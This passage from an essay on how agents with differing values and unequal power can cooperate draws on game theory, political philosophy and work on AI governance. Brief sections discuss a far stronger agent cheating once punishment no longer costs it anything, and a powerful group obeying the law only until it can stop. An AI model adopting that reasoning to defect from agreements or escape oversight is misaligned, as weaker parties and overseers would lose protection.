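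This does not work if each group wants as much as possible of one very specific thing and will accept no substitute. Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that groups with similar values may then have less to offer each other than groups with different values. For example, Annie and Bob both care about worship, but they worship different gods, and nobody can worship both at once. Either of them could probably make a better deal with Claudia, who cares mostly about the environment.

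Trade can also help a minority whose concerns take few resources to satisfy. If most people care little about the welfare of digital minds, those who do care could pay the rest to treat such minds well. But a majority could ban something it does not value, even if a minority values it highly. And if a few people have all the power, they may not need to bargain with anyone else.

### When it pays to keep a promise

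Victoria cannot watch everything Paul eats, so she needs what Ord calls factual trust, the confidence that Paul is keeping the agreement. She also needs counterfactual trust, the confidence that he would not have given up meat anyway. This is harder to secure because even Paul may not know what he would have done. Ord therefore expects moral trades to work best over short periods and between friends or people known to be honest.

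Game theorists study factual trust with the prisoner's dilemma, in which two agents each choose whether to keep a bargain or cheat. Four letters stand for the possible payoffs:

| Letter | What the agent receives | Example |
|---|---|---|
| T, the temptation | Payoff for cheating a partner who keeps the bargain | 5 |
| R, the reward | Payoff if both keep it | 3 |
| P, the punishment | Payoff if both cheat | 1 |
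| S, the sucker's payoff | Payoff for keeping it while the partner cheats | 0 |

Each agent measures these payoffs by its own values, so one might be counting trees and the other calculations. If they meet only once, each does better by cheating, whatever the other does. Cheating gets it 5 instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other cheats. So both cheat and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by cooperating.

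Now suppose that after every round there is a probability *w* that they meet again. Each follows a simple rule, which is to keep the bargain until the other cheats and then to cheat forever. An agent that always keeps the bargain can expect a total of

R + *w*R + *w*²R + … = R / (1 − *w*)

An agent that cheats gets T at once and P in every later round, for a total of

T + *w*P + *w*²P + … = T + *w*P / (1 − *w*)

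Keeping the bargain is at least as good if R / (1 − *w*) ≥ T + *w*P / (1 − *w*). Multiplying both sides by 1 − *w* gives R ≥ T − *w*(T − P), and therefore

*w* ≥ (T − R) / (T − P)

With the payoffs in the table, honesty does at least as well as cheating only if the chance of meeting again is at least (5 − 3) / (5 − 1) = 0.5. If the chance is 0.9, an honest agent can expect a total payoff of 30 and a cheat 14. If it is 0.2, an honest agent can expect 3.75 and a cheat 5.25.

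No other rule can keep both agents honest in every round when *w* is below this threshold, because an agent that always cheats gets at least P in every round. More forgiving rules can require a higher chance of meeting again. Suppose each agent copies the other's last move. An agent that cheats gains T − R = 2 now, and it can restore cooperation by staying honest in the next round while its partner cheats, which loses it R − S = 3. The expected loss is 3*w*, so honesty does at least as well as cheating only if *w* is at least two-thirds.

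This calculation holds even if the agents have different final values, but each must notice when the other cheats and be able to punish it. That may not be possible when one is much more powerful.

Agents who will not meet again need some other protection. Ord suggests that each could deposit money with a third party and lose it for breaking the agreement, much as a court can make an actor pay for walking out on a film. He also points out that someone who thinks lying and breaking promises are always wrong makes a good trading partner. Under most forms of consequentialism, by contrast, a person should break a deal if doing so would have better results and nobody could find out or enforce it. Some values therefore make cooperation easier, but this gives the dependence claim only limited support, because Victoria can rely on Paul's honesty without sharing his views about animals or poverty.

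### Why agents fight when a bargain would suit both

Wars destroy lives and resources, so two countries that could foresee the result of a war would do better to agree on that result without fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, Fearon (1995) asks why even rational leaders sometimes fail to do this.

In his example, two people have to divide $100. Either can start a fight that costs each of them $20 and gives each an even chance of taking the whole $100. Fighting is therefore worth 0.5 × 100 − 20 = $30 to each, and both would prefer any division that gives each of them more than $30. More generally, suppose A would win with probability *p*, and fighting would cost the two sides *c*<sub>A</sub> and *c*<sub>B</sub>, measured as shares of the prize. If neither side likes or dislikes risk, both prefer peace whenever A's share is between *p* − *c*<sub>A</sub> and *p* + *c*<sub>B</sub>.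 This range widens as the costs of fighting rise.

Private information can prevent the two sides from finding a bargain in this range. If each is certain of winning, each expects to gain $100 − $20 = $80 from fighting, and no division of $100 gives both of them that much. They could compare their strength to correct the mistake, but each has a reason to exaggerate to get a better deal. A strong side may therefore be unable to convince the other of its strength without fighting.

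Sometimes both sides know the facts but cannot bind themselves to a promise. Suppose the $100 arrives next year, when one side will have a 95% chance of winning. If they wait, the stronger side can expect 95 − 20 = $75 from a fight, so the weaker side will get at most $25. The weaker side can fight now, while the chances are even, and expect 50 − 20 = $30. Both would prefer a firm agreement to take $50 each, but the side growing stronger cannot guarantee that it will not demand more next year.

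Powell (2006) argues in *War as a Commitment Problem* that private information is a poor explanation of long wars, because after several years both sides in a civil war usually know a good deal about each other's strength and determination. Powell shows that many conflicts can arise because the balance of power is about to change quickly. A country may also fight because keeping an army ready forever would cost more than trying to remove the threat.

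Fearon's remaining explanation is that some goods cannot be divided. He finds this less convincing because people can usually divide a good indirectly, for example by paying compensation. The United States bought Louisiana from France, and Mafia bosses have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts. In the dispute over the Spanish throne that preceded the war between France and Prussia, the two candidates could in theory have taken turns as king, although custom made this unthinkable.

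Powell goes further and argues that fights over indivisible goods happen because the two sides can't make binding promises. Ann and Ben, for example, could draw lots for the seat if something made the loser accept the result.

None of these explanations requires the two sides to have different values. The people dividing the $100 both want money, just as Ann and Ben both want to live. But values can make a bargain harder to reach. Fearon notes that rulers could trade territory more easily before the rise of nationalism. His argument also does not apply to anyone who enjoys fighting for its own sake.

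Aims can matter too. Powell describes how British leaders became more willing to fight Hitler as they learned more about what he wanted. A few days before the war, the foreign secretary, Lord Halifax, wrote that he could see no way of accommodating Hitler if Hitler really wanted to annex land in the East. It is therefore hard to blame the war on British ignorance of Hitler's aims. But Britain also had good reason to doubt that Hitler would keep a bargain, so the war does not show that no bargain could have suited both sides.

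### When one side minds what the other does

A and B traded easily because B did not care how A used its land. Now suppose that B hates forests and loses *h* for each unit of land that A plants with trees. If B sells A a unit of land and A plants trees on it, B loses the 1 that the land was worth to it, plus *h*. Each unit of energy is worth 3 to B, so B will not sell a unit of land for less than (1 + *h*)/3 units of energy. A will give at most 3 units of energy for it, because A values a unit of land three times as much as a unit of energy.

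| *h*, B's loss per unit of land A uses | Lowest price B accepts, in energy | Highest price A pays |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 3 |
| 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 5 | 2 | 3 |
| 8 | 3 | 3 |

B gains a lot from swapping one unit of land for one of energy when it does not mind forests, but it gains nothing from the same swap when *h* is 2. When *h* is 8, the two agents' exchange rates are equal, so neither can gain from trading.

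When *h* is greater than 8, B would rather buy land from A. A wants at least 3 units of energy for each unit of land, and giving up that energy lowers B's utility by at least 9, while taking over the land raises it by 1 + *h*. If the land would lie unused, B gains just *h*, and will give A that much energy to leave it empty only when *h* is greater than 9.

Both sides still benefit from such a payment if A really wants to plant trees. But suppose *h* is 12 and A no longer wants forests. A would leave its land empty anyway, but if it threatens to plant trees, B may pay up to 4 units of energy per unit of land to stop it. The more B hates forests, the more A can demand. An agent that does not share B's values can therefore profit from learning what they are.

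### Threats

Moorhouse and MacAskill regard threats as one of the main dangers to a future that depends on trade. Suppose that Bob cares a lot about animals and Alice does not. She could threaten to mistreat many of them unless he gives her some of his resources. If he refuses, she may carry out the threat. If he agrees, she may use the resources for things he considers worthless. Either way, Bob would probably think the world would have been better without Alice, whereas Victoria has no such reason to regret meeting Paul.

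Offers of moral trade can give people a reason to start doing things that others object to. Ord mentions that someone who sees nothing wrong with eating meat might start eating it in the hope that a vegetarian will pay him to stop. He thinks the damage would be limited, because vegetarians would stop making such offers if they believed they did more harm than good. This is less reassuring when the other party makes a threat. If Alice threatens to harm animals unless Bob pays her, Bob can decide never to pay, but that protects the animals only if Alice believes him and has no other reason to harm them.

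Even a few threats could do great damage if people carried them out. On many moral views, terrible suffering is worse than great happiness is good, and it may also take fewer resources to produce. Suppose a galaxy full of misery is as bad as 20 happy galaxies are good. If 95 galaxies out of 100 are happy and people use the other five to carry out threats, the total is 95 − 5 × 20 = −5, which is worse than an empty universe. People with good values may also be less willing to make threats, so they could lose most of their resources to extortion even if nobody carried out a threat.

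Moorhouse and MacAskill suggest that superintelligent AI could make contracts impossible to break, which would solve many of the problems of trust. But the same AI might also guarantee threats, which work best when the victim believes them. A law against extortion would help, although Moorhouse and MacAskill are unsure whether groups with different values would all accept one and keep to it. Little research on the subject is public, partly because people worry that writing about threats will encourage them.

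### Values that condemn how others live

In *Three Worlds Collide*, Yudkowsky (2009) imagines a case in which *h* is enormous on both sides. A human spaceship meets aliens the crew call the Babyeaters. Each adult has about a hundred children and eats nearly all of them. The children can already talk, and they scream as they die. The parents love their children and regard killing them as the noblest sacrifice.

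In *The Baby-Eating Aliens (1/8)*, the ship's psychologist works out how the aliens came to eat their children. Their ancestors raised their young together in pens but could not feed them all. The tribe did better when it reduced the number of children, and it punished any parent who tried to spare one. Feelings of honour, friendship and loyalty later developed from the instincts that enforced this rule. The aliens' word for "good" means "to eat children", and they use the same symbol for "wrong" and "mercy". By the time of the story, they have the technology to limit births but choose not to use it.

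The Babyeaters are good at cooperating. They leave their ship undefended as a gesture of goodwill and send the humans a huge part of their records. They have not fought a war among themselves for a long time. The two species have no need to compete for resources, since each has its own planets. Yet the humans cannot bear to let the Babyeaters' children die, and in Babyeater fiction, aliens who spare their children are monsters to exterminate. Each side would be harmed, by its own standards, if the other simply carried on as usual at home.

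A third species, the Super Happy People, wants to abolish suffering everywhere, including human pain. It offers a compromise in which all three species would change. For example, humans would lose the capacity for pain, and the Babyeaters would eat their young before the young became conscious. This resembles the society that is both blissful and wise, except that each side has to give up part of what it values. The Super Happy People are far more powerful than the others, so refusing is dangerous. Yudkowsky wrote two endings. In one, the Super Happy People alter humanity. In the other, humans destroy the star of one of their own colonies to cut off the route to Earth.

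The Babyeaters' history suggests one way to live with people whose conduct seems terrible. They used to fight every war until one side was extinct. After they discovered science, they came to believe that a large group who did wrong had probably made a reasonable mistake, so there was no need to kill them all. But they tolerated only mistakes, and still executed anyone they thought was flawed by nature. This tolerance would not protect humans who knew all the facts about the Babyeaters' way of life and still thought it was wrong to eat a child.

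## How much freedom can a society of different minds allow?

Individual freedom is the range of actions an agent may take based on its own values without anyone else's permission. It matters more when people's values differ, because no single plan suits everyone. Suppose a council decides how all 100 residents of a town spend their Sundays. If every resident loves fishing, the council can send them all to the river and nobody loses much. If the residents are split evenly among ten favorite pastimes, any single order suits only ten of them, but all 100 can do what they prefer if the council lets them choose.

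Freedom also has greater drawbacks when values differ, because people may use it in ways that others cannot accept. In a town where everyone likes fishing, nobody minds what the neighbours do on Sunday. But if one resident likes to set dogs on badgers, many of the others would give up some of their own freedom to stop him. The humans in Yudkowsky's story could not accept what the Babyeaters did, even though the Babyeaters did it on their own planets.

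### Rules for people who want different things

The best-known liberal answer is the harm principle, from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859). Mill held that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others. In his view, society may not force a person to act for his own good, although friends may argue with him. Mill compared people to plants, which cannot all thrive in the same climate, and thought everyone could learn from other people's experiments in living.

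How much freedom a society can allow depends largely on what it counts as harm. Disgust at a neighbour's religion is real distress, but a principle that counted it as harm would protect almost no one. Mill argued that your feelings about your neighbour's beliefs do not weigh against his own, any more than a thief's desire for a purse weighs against the owner's desire to keep it. He strongly disapproved of Mormon polygamy, which the American government later banned, but he opposed a crusade against it by outsiders as long as unhappy members could leave.

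In *The Road to Serfdom* (1944), the economist Friedrich Hayek compared good laws to the rules of the road. These rules set which side drivers keep to but not where they go, so people with very different aims can all use them. A government that planned the whole economy would have to rank hospitals, theatres and cheap milk by importance, and Hayek thought that people share no such ranking. He argued that they can live together without one if they obey the same general rules.

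In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), the philosopher Robert Nozick doubted that any one society could be ideal for people as different as the Buddha, Elizabeth Taylor and Henry Ford. He proposed a framework in which people form communities and live by whatever rules they choose. A community could ban alcohol or private property, but the framework as a whole could not. Anyone could leave their community.

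Leaving a community is hard for many people. Someone with no savings and no friends outside it may have the right to go but nowhere to live. Children never chose their community. Nozick accepted that they must somehow learn what alternatives exist, but a strict community may regard such lessons as an attack on its way of life.

The difficulty would grow if communities could create minds that wanted exactly the life those communities offered, because these minds would be free to leave but would never want to. In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis feared that one generation would gain the power to fix the values of all later ones, much as a poultry-keeper raises birds for purposes the birds know nothing about. Carlsmith, who discusses the book, does not think tolerance alone removes this worry. Even if everyone alive helped choose those values, they might be a tiny fraction of the people affected.

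John Rawls, another American philosopher, asked what would make liberal rules last. In sixteenth-century Europe, both Catholics and Protestants thought that a ruler should suppress heresy. Where they tolerated each other, it was often because neither side could win. Rawls called such a truce a *modus vivendi*, and pointed out that a side that grew strong enough to win would have no reason to keep it. In *Political Liberalism* (1993), he hoped instead for an "overlapping consensus", in which each group supports the same principles for its own moral reasons. One church might believe that God takes no pleasure in forced worship, and atheists might believe that people need to make their own mistakes, so neither group would give up tolerance after winning a majority.

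### Do common rules need common values?

Rawls's consensus requires people to share some values, at least about how to treat one another. A critic of liberalism can argue that Hayek's rules require this too. If drivers stopped at red lights only when they saw a policeman, the town would need a policeman at every junction and someone to watch the policemen.

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that societies manage with much less agreement than this suggests. Most of them work at Google DeepMind, though they write in a personal capacity. They reject the idea that rational people with enough time and information would eventually agree, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They compare society to a patchwork quilt, with courts, legislatures, customs and habits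 of compromise as the stitches that hold it together.

According to Leibo and colleagues, people obey rules they dislike for several reasons. A man who loses a court case may accept the result because he thinks the procedure was valid. Others obey out of habit, out of fear of punishment, or because they benefit from the system. Many white Southerners never agreed with the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling against segregated schools, but the federal government enforced it.

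Fear of punishment cannot be everyone's reason for following the rules, because somebody has to enforce them. Self-interest and habit may keep police and courts working in ordinary times. But in a crisis, when a president orders soldiers to ignore a court, it matters whether enough soldiers think courts should decide. Leibo and colleagues accept that societies rely on some widely held norms, such as the condemnation of war crimes, though they see these as products of history rather than timeless truths. A society may therefore need some agreement about procedure, but it can leave people's other final values alone.

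Research on ethnic diversity and trust might seem to test this, since people may expect to share fewer values with someone from a different background. *Ethnic Diversity and Social Trust* (Dinesen, Schaeffer and Sønderskov, 2020) combined 1,001 estimates from 87 studies. On average, people in more diverse places trusted others less, but the correlation was only −0.0256 after the studies had adjusted for other factors. By a rough calculation, diversity would explain about 0.7% of the differences in trust between places. The relationship was about twice as strong for trust in neighbours as for trust in strangers. In comparisons of whole countries, it was too weak to distinguish from zero. *Diversity as an opportunity or a challenge?* (2020), which compared students across countries, found that trust rose with diversity up to a point, then fell.

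But ethnicity is a poor measure of values. Dinesen and colleagues define it broadly to include language, religion, nationality and physical appearance. We may learn something about a person's values from his religion, but we can't tell from his skin colour whether he would put his father in a nursing home. Two brothers can disagree about God and politics while each agrees with a neighbour whose grandparents came from another continent.

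Differing aims are only one possible explanation for the lower trust in diverse areas. People there may have fewer friends in common who could warn them about a cheat, or may understand one another less easily, and the analysis could not separate these explanations. They also trusted members of their own ethnic group slightly less, which suspicion of outsiders alone would not explain. A better test would measure neighbours' values directly and see whether those who disagreed trusted one another less.

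### The prude and the lewd man

Even if people accept common rules, a rule that protects private choices can produce a result that nobody wants. The economist Amartya Sen proved a version of this in *The Impossibility of a Paretian Liberal* (1970). He began with liberties that hardly anyone would dispute, such as the freedom to sleep on your back or your belly, even if most of the community wants you to sleep on your back.

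In Sen's main example, a prude and a lewd man have one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover* between them.

| Outcome | The prude's ranking | The lewd man's ranking |
|---|---|---|
| *a*: the prude reads the book | 2nd | 1st |
| *b*: the lewd man reads it | 3rd | 2nd |
| *c*: nobody reads it | 1st | 3rd |

The prude wants to throw the book away, but he would rather read it himself than let the lewd man enjoy it. The lewd man would like to read it, but he would prefer that the prude read it.

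Suppose that society tries to rank the three outcomes and respects each man's freedom to decide whether he himself reads the book:

1. The choice between *a* and *c* is up to the prude, because the only difference is whether he reads it. He prefers *c*, so society must rank *c* above *a*.
2. The choice between *b* and *c* is up to the lewd man in the same way. He prefers *b*, so society must rank *b* above *c*.
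3. Both men prefer *a* to *b*. By the Pareto principle, which says that society should prefer whatever everyone prefers, society must rank *a* above *b*.

Society then prefers *c* to *a*, *a* to *b*, and *b* to *c*, so its preferences are circular, like those of the man with the tea, coffee and cocoa. Whichever outcome it picks, it ranks another one higher. Sen proved that no method of ranking outcomes can work for every possible set of preferences, satisfy the Pareto principle, and give at least two people the final say over even one pair of outcomes each.

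Some critics said that Sen had misdescribed liberalism. Sen replied that they were arguing about a definition and had not questioned the theorem. Nozick answered that rights remove some options from society's control and leave society to rank only the rest. The rights themselves do not rank outcomes. This avoids the circular ranking, but if each man simply uses his rights, the lewd man gets the book, even though both men would have preferred the prude to have it.

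The two men could make a contract in which the prude agrees to read the book and the lewd man agrees not to. But someone would have to check that the prude reads it, since he would still rather not. In this case, they may not need a contract. If the prude has to choose first and knows the lewd man will take the book if he refuses, he will read it himself.

Choosing in turn does not always help. The philosopher Allan Gibbard imagined two neighbours, Alice and Bob, who loathe each other. Alice loves blue and hates red, while Bob loves green and hates yellow. Each would accept the colour they hate on their own house if the other had to do the same. If they are free to choose, Alice paints her house blue and Bob paints his green, whoever goes first, although both would prefer a red house beside a yellow one. This is a prisoner's dilemma, and they can reach the outcome they both prefer only through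 a binding agreement.

Another solution is to limit the Pareto principle. A follower of Mill could say that people's unanimous wishes should settle which rights everyone has, but not override how each person then uses them. Alice and Bob would then be denied two ugly houses, which does not seem a great loss to liberty.

The paradox also disappears if people have no nosy preferences about what others do with their own books and walls. Sen suggested that liberty may depend less on any voting rule than on people coming to respect one another's personal choices. If so, a society whose members want very different things still benefits from sharing one value, respect for those choices.

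On the philosopher Philip Pettit's account, this is a fragile basis for freedom, because people are unfree whenever someone else can interfere with them at will. A servant with an easygoing master is not free, because the master could change his mind. *The impossibility of a Paretian republican?* shows that Pettit's kind of freedom faces a version of Sen's paradox, and that its defenders cannot easily escape it by restricting people's preferences. That seems right, since a person whose freedom depends on incurious neighbours is in much the same position as the servant.

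### Neighbours who love paperclips

The value of minding one's own business could extend to minds very unlike ours. In *Being nicer than Clippy*, Carlsmith imagines a sect of people who want to spend nearly all their money on paperclips. They are kind, obey the law, and stack their boxes of paperclips neatly in their backyards. Their neighbours might think this a waste, but other people in the street collect stamps or watch bad television. Carlsmith calls the wish to stop them a "meddling preference".

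He uses the sect to separate two fears about a machine that wants paperclips. One is that it will kill people and take what they own. The other is that its values, rather than ours, will decide what happens to most of the universe. Liberal societies already have strong rules against murder and theft, and people may use force to defend themselves. It is much less clear that people may use force against someone for wanting to use empty land differently.

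Suppose the sect works harder and cooperates better than everyone else, and comes to own most of the world without breaking a law. Other people keep large, secure backyards, but nearly all the galaxies within reach become paperclips. Carlsmith thinks this would be a catastrophic waste. Still, he compares it to losing a race for uninhabited territory rather than to being invaded, and thinks it would not justify the same violence as an invasion would.

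This distinction is helpful, but Carlsmith stipulates that the sect will keep obeying the law even when nobody can force it to. A real group's neighbours could not know that. Even if they had no objection to paperclips, they might reasonably worry about the group's growing power, because it might be obeying the law only until it is strong enough to stop.

Carlsmith does not think tolerance should protect cruelty done in private. A parent may not torture a child at home, and he thinks people should likewise not be allowed to create suffering digital minds on a home computer. He would therefore not leave the Babyeaters alone merely because their children are on their own planet. But he thinks that if we share the world with AIs that deserve moral concern, a difference in values alone would not justify denying them any influence over it. He also admits that a society could respect property and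 the law while love, joy and even consciousness disappeared from it, so people who care about those things must do more than keep the peace.

### One in a million

Most liberal rules allow people to act first and punish them if they cause harm. This works tolerably well when one person can do only limited damage. A murderer may kill someone before the police arrest him, but society survives, and the punishment deters others. This approach does not work if one person can destroy the society.

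Suppose that one agent in a million would use its freedom to cause ruin if it had the means. If *n* agents have the means and each decides independently, the chance that at least one would do it is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)<sup>*n*</sup>

| Agents with the means | Chance that at least one would cause ruin |
|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% |
| 1 million | 63% |
| 10 million | 99.995% |

The agents' values are the same in every row. A society with a thousand such agents could trust them all and probably be safe, but a society of ten million that did the same would almost certainly not be, even though 999,999 in every million are harmless. Education or better upbringing would help, but even if it made dangerous agents ten times rarer, a society of ten million would still face a 63% risk.

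In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom uses this problem to argue for surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn without being able to put them back. Most have been white, meaning useful, or grey, meaning mixed. A black ball would be an invention that by default destroys the civilisation that makes it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but physicists in the 1930s did not know they would. Bostrom asks what would have happened if anyone could have released the energy of the atom by running a current through a piece of metal between two sheets of glass.

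People might try to avoid drawing a black ball, but stopping research everywhere is difficult, and nobody knows in advance which discovery to avoid. They might try to change everyone's motives, but the table shows how few exceptions would be enough for a disaster. Bostrom therefore thinks a civilisation could survive some black balls only with very effective preventive policing, and others only with effective global government. He illustrates such policing with a "freedom tag", a collar with cameras and microphones that everyone has to wear. Computers monitor the recordings and alert an officer if the wearer seems to be making a weapon. He does not claim to know that the urn contains a black ball.

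The people who run such a system could use it to stay in power forever. Earlier tyrants had to worry about conspiracies, which are hard to organise when everyone wears a microphone. Bostrom recognises this danger. Whether it outweighs the benefit of surveillance depends partly on how many agents are capable of causing ruin. Suppose that permanent tyranny is half as bad as ruin and that surveillance stops 99% of attempts. With a million capable agents, surveillance cuts the risk of ruin from 63% to about 1%, which would be worth having even if tyranny were certain to follow. With a thousand, it removes a risk of only 0.1%, so it is not worth having if it raises the chance of tyranny by more than 0.2%.

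Nobody knows any of these numbers. A government that wanted more power would have a strong reason to exaggerate the danger, and it could say the evidence was too dangerous to publish.

Honest officials would also make mistakes. Suppose one person in a population of a million is guilty. A system that wrongly accused one harmless person in a thousand would accuse about a thousand innocent people. That might be tolerable if an accusation led to a phone call, but not if it led to prison. The officials could also misjudge which activities were dangerous and ban research that would have led to a vaccine. With the ban enforced, nobody could discover the mistake by breaking it.

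### One authority or many

Leibo and colleagues prefer to spread power among many authorities that overlap and check one another. Their proposals mostly concern how AI systems should behave. A system should know enough about its setting to act appropriately there. For example, a mildly offensive joke may be fine from an AI that helps comedians but not from one that answers customers' complaints, so a single standard would not suit both. Communities should also be able to adapt a system to their own norms. It should keep learning from approval and disapproval, and users, developers, platforms and regulators should each control part of what it does.

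They think it may be impossible to remove the desire for power from every human and machine, and would rather make sure that no person, machine or alliance can get enough power to dominate the rest. Bostrom's collar, at least if one organisation controls it, requires that organisation to have such power.

But having many authorities is a weakness when one failure is enough to cause disaster. If 200 countries each had an independent 99% chance of enforcing a ban on some weapon, the chance that all would succeed is 0.99<sup>200</sup>, or about 13%. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that collective action is hard, since a country may wait for others to move first or benefit from their precautions without taking its own. They also point out that "preventing human extinction" sounds like a goal everyone shares until people have to decide what to give up for it, and that some cultures put sacred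 values above survival.

A single authority can enforce a ban more effectively than many separate ones, but it is less likely to discover that the ban was a mistake. If one country forbids a useful medicine, its citizens can see people in neighbouring countries getting well, but a worldwide ban would remove that comparison. This suggests using uniform rules for the few things that could ruin everyone, and local rules for the rest. Leibo and colleagues allow for something similar, since they would let the company that supplies a general AI model keep basic safeguards in it while others adapt it for their own uses. Keeping the list of uniform rules short is difficult because every group has something it considers intolerable.

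### Groups that reject the rules

A group can reject liberal values without causing much trouble. A strict religious order may think freedom is bad for the soul, but if its members live by themselves and let people leave, they fit easily into Nozick's framework. A group that wants everyone to live its way can also fit in if it relies on persuasion. Nozick called such people missionaries and distinguished them from imperialists, who would force their way of life on others. He admitted that his framework could never satisfy the imperialists.

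Rawls thought that even an intolerant sect should keep its freedom until others had good reason to fear for their safety. People who grow up with equal liberty often come to value it, so the sect may become more tolerant over time. If it does not, he thought a just society would have to contain its doctrines, as people contain war and disease. Leibo and colleagues similarly expect social pressure and sanctions, backed by the state's force, to deal with most people who break a community's norms. Carlsmith says that liberal societies need "hard power" against those who will not respect other people's boundaries.

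Liberalism favours some values over others. Under it, a man who believes that God commands him to convert his neighbours by force loses something he cares about more than his life and gets nothing he values in return. Carlsmith concedes that liberalism takes a stand and probably draws on specifically human values to do so. Its defenders can say only that it allows more ways of life than the man's own plan would.

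The thinkers disagree mostly about when to act. Mill and Rawls would wait for harm or a serious threat of it, which gives an intolerant group time to change its mind. A society that has discovered one of Bostrom's "black balls", a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it, cannot wait. It has to restrain people who have done no harm, most of whom never would. In both cases, the people who keep the rules must be strong enough to stop anyone who rejects them.

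## What happens when some minds are far more capable than others?

In *Of Justice*, part of his *Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagined that we lived among creatures who could reason but were so weak in body and mind that they could never resist us or make us regret how we treated them. He thought that humanity would require us to treat them gently, but that we would owe them no justice and they could own nothing. They would have to hand over whatever we wanted, and only our compassion would protect them. He would not call this a society, because a society "supposes a degree of equality".

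Hume's reason was that rules of justice exist because they are useful. Nobody needs property rights in air, since there is enough for everyone. Friends who cared about each other as much as themselves would not need a fence between their fields. He also thought that seizing any means of safety after a shipwreck was no crime, whoever owned it, so he would not have blamed Ann or Ben for fighting over the seat. A rule against robbing creatures who can never fight back would be equally useless to the people who had to obey it.

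We are in this position towards animals. According to Hume, Europeans were tempted to imagine themselves in the same position towards American Indians, and abandoned justice and even humanity towards them. Men in many countries had reduced women to something like slavery, but Hume thought women could usually win over enough men to share in the rights of society.

If Hobbes was right, no human being is as helpless as Hume's creatures. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind as Concerning Their Felicity and Misery*, a chapter of *Leviathan*, he wrote that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. He thought people were even more equal in mind, and joked that the best sign of this was that everyone is content with their own share of wisdom. This equality makes people dangerous to one another, because everybody has some hope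 of winning a fight. It also gives everybody a reason to want peace, since even the strongest person can be attacked while asleep.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), the philosopher David Gauthier used similar reasoning to describe morality as a bargain in which self-interested people accept limits on their conduct because each does better if everyone accepts them. Anyone who has nothing to offer and cannot hurt the others has no place in such a bargain. Gauthier recognised this, and accepted that a much stronger party may gain most by coercing a weaker one and have no reason to refrain. His theory is hard to believe as an account of right and wrong, because a helpless child has as strong a claim as anyone not to be robbed. But he may still be right about how little protection self-interest gives the weak.

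### When punishment stops hurting

The repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how inequality can ruin a bargain. In the earlier example, where T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, two agents could keep each other honest if the chance of meeting again was at least (T − R) / (T − P) = 0.5. A much stronger agent may not suffer so badly from its partner's hostility. Suppose that it gets more than 1 in each round after it has cheated:

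| Stronger agent's payoff under punishment | Chance of meeting again needed to keep it honest | Average number of rounds at that chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 3 |
| 2.5 | 0.8 | 5 |
| 2.9 | 0.95 | 21 |
| 3 or more | No chance is enough | – |

If the stronger agent gets 3 points from a hostile partner, it does as well as it would with a cooperative one. It can therefore cheat, keep the extra 2 points and lose nothing later.

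The stronger agent can still punish the weaker one, so it can rely on the weaker agent's honesty, but the weaker agent cannot rely on the stronger one's. If the weaker agent realises this, it will not cooperate. When the stronger agent's punishment payoff is 2.9, the weaker agent loses 2 points a round from this failure to cooperate and the stronger agent loses only 0.1, so the stronger agent has little reason to make itself trustworthy.

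Strength may also increase the temptation to cheat. If cheating yields 50 instead of 5, the chance of meeting again must be at least 47/49, or about 0.96, to sustain cooperation, even if punishment is as severe as before.

An outside authority can help by punishing cheating. If a court fined the stronger agent 1.9 points in every round after it cheated, the agent's payoff in those rounds would fall from 2.9 to 1 and the threshold would return to 0.5. *Institutional AI* (Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues, 2026) proposes governing groups of AI agents this way, with monitoring, rewards and sanctions that make obedience each agent's best choice. Sanctions work only if the strongest agent cannot ignore the authority that imposes them.

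### Experiments with people of different ability

Economists have studied how intelligence affects cooperation when people play such games for money. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2016), in *Intelligence, Personality and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, gave students at the University of Warwick a reasoning test and divided them into higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups, without telling them why. The members of each group then played a repeated prisoner's dilemma with one another. The payoffs were T = 50, R = 48, P = 25 and S = 12, and after each round there was a 75% chance that the same pair would play another.

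The higher-scoring and lower-scoring groups cooperated about equally often at first. With practice, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the higher-scoring group but stayed at about 40% in the lower-scoring group. This was partly because lower-scoring players more often cheated just after both sides had cooperated, which risked a long series of payoffs of 48 for a single payoff of 50. Proto and colleagues compare this to experiments in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it.

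When the chance of another round was only 50%, both groups cooperated little, apart from one unusual session, so the higher-scoring players were not simply kinder. With these payoffs, players can sustain cooperation if the chance of another round is at least (50 − 48) / (50 − 25) = 0.08, so both groups could have done so. Two agents may therefore fail to cooperate even when the chance of meeting again is high enough to sustain cooperation.

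*Intelligence, Errors and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* (Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos, 2022) reports a later experiment with 214 people in Heidelberg, comparing groups sorted by IQ with mixed groups. The less able players had IQs of about 76 to 106, and the more able about 102 to 127. Mixing them increased cooperation and average earnings. Compared with playing only among themselves, the less able players learned to cooperate faster and earned more, while the more able players earned less and were less likely to cooperate again after a partner had cheated them. Proto and colleagues explain this harsher behaviour with a model in which less able players make more mistakes in carrying out their strategies, and forgiving strategies do worse against partners who make more mistakes.

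The players in that experiment did not know one another's scores. Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues found in *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions* that revealing players' intelligence reduced cooperation, because the more able players placed less trust in partners of lower ability. In one version of another game, where two players had to coordinate but wanted different outcomes, the more able players tried to force their preferred outcome.

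These experiments suggest that people of different abilities can cooperate, sometimes better than they would if separated by ability. They are much weaker evidence about a larger gap, because everyone in the laboratory had the same two choices and the same payoffs. A player with an IQ of 127 could not use it to empty a partner's account or avoid retaliation, and got 25 like anyone else when both sides cheated. The experimenters had fixed the balance of power, so intelligence affected only how well people played. A far more capable agent in the real world might change that balance, raising its payoff under punishment from 1 towards 3.

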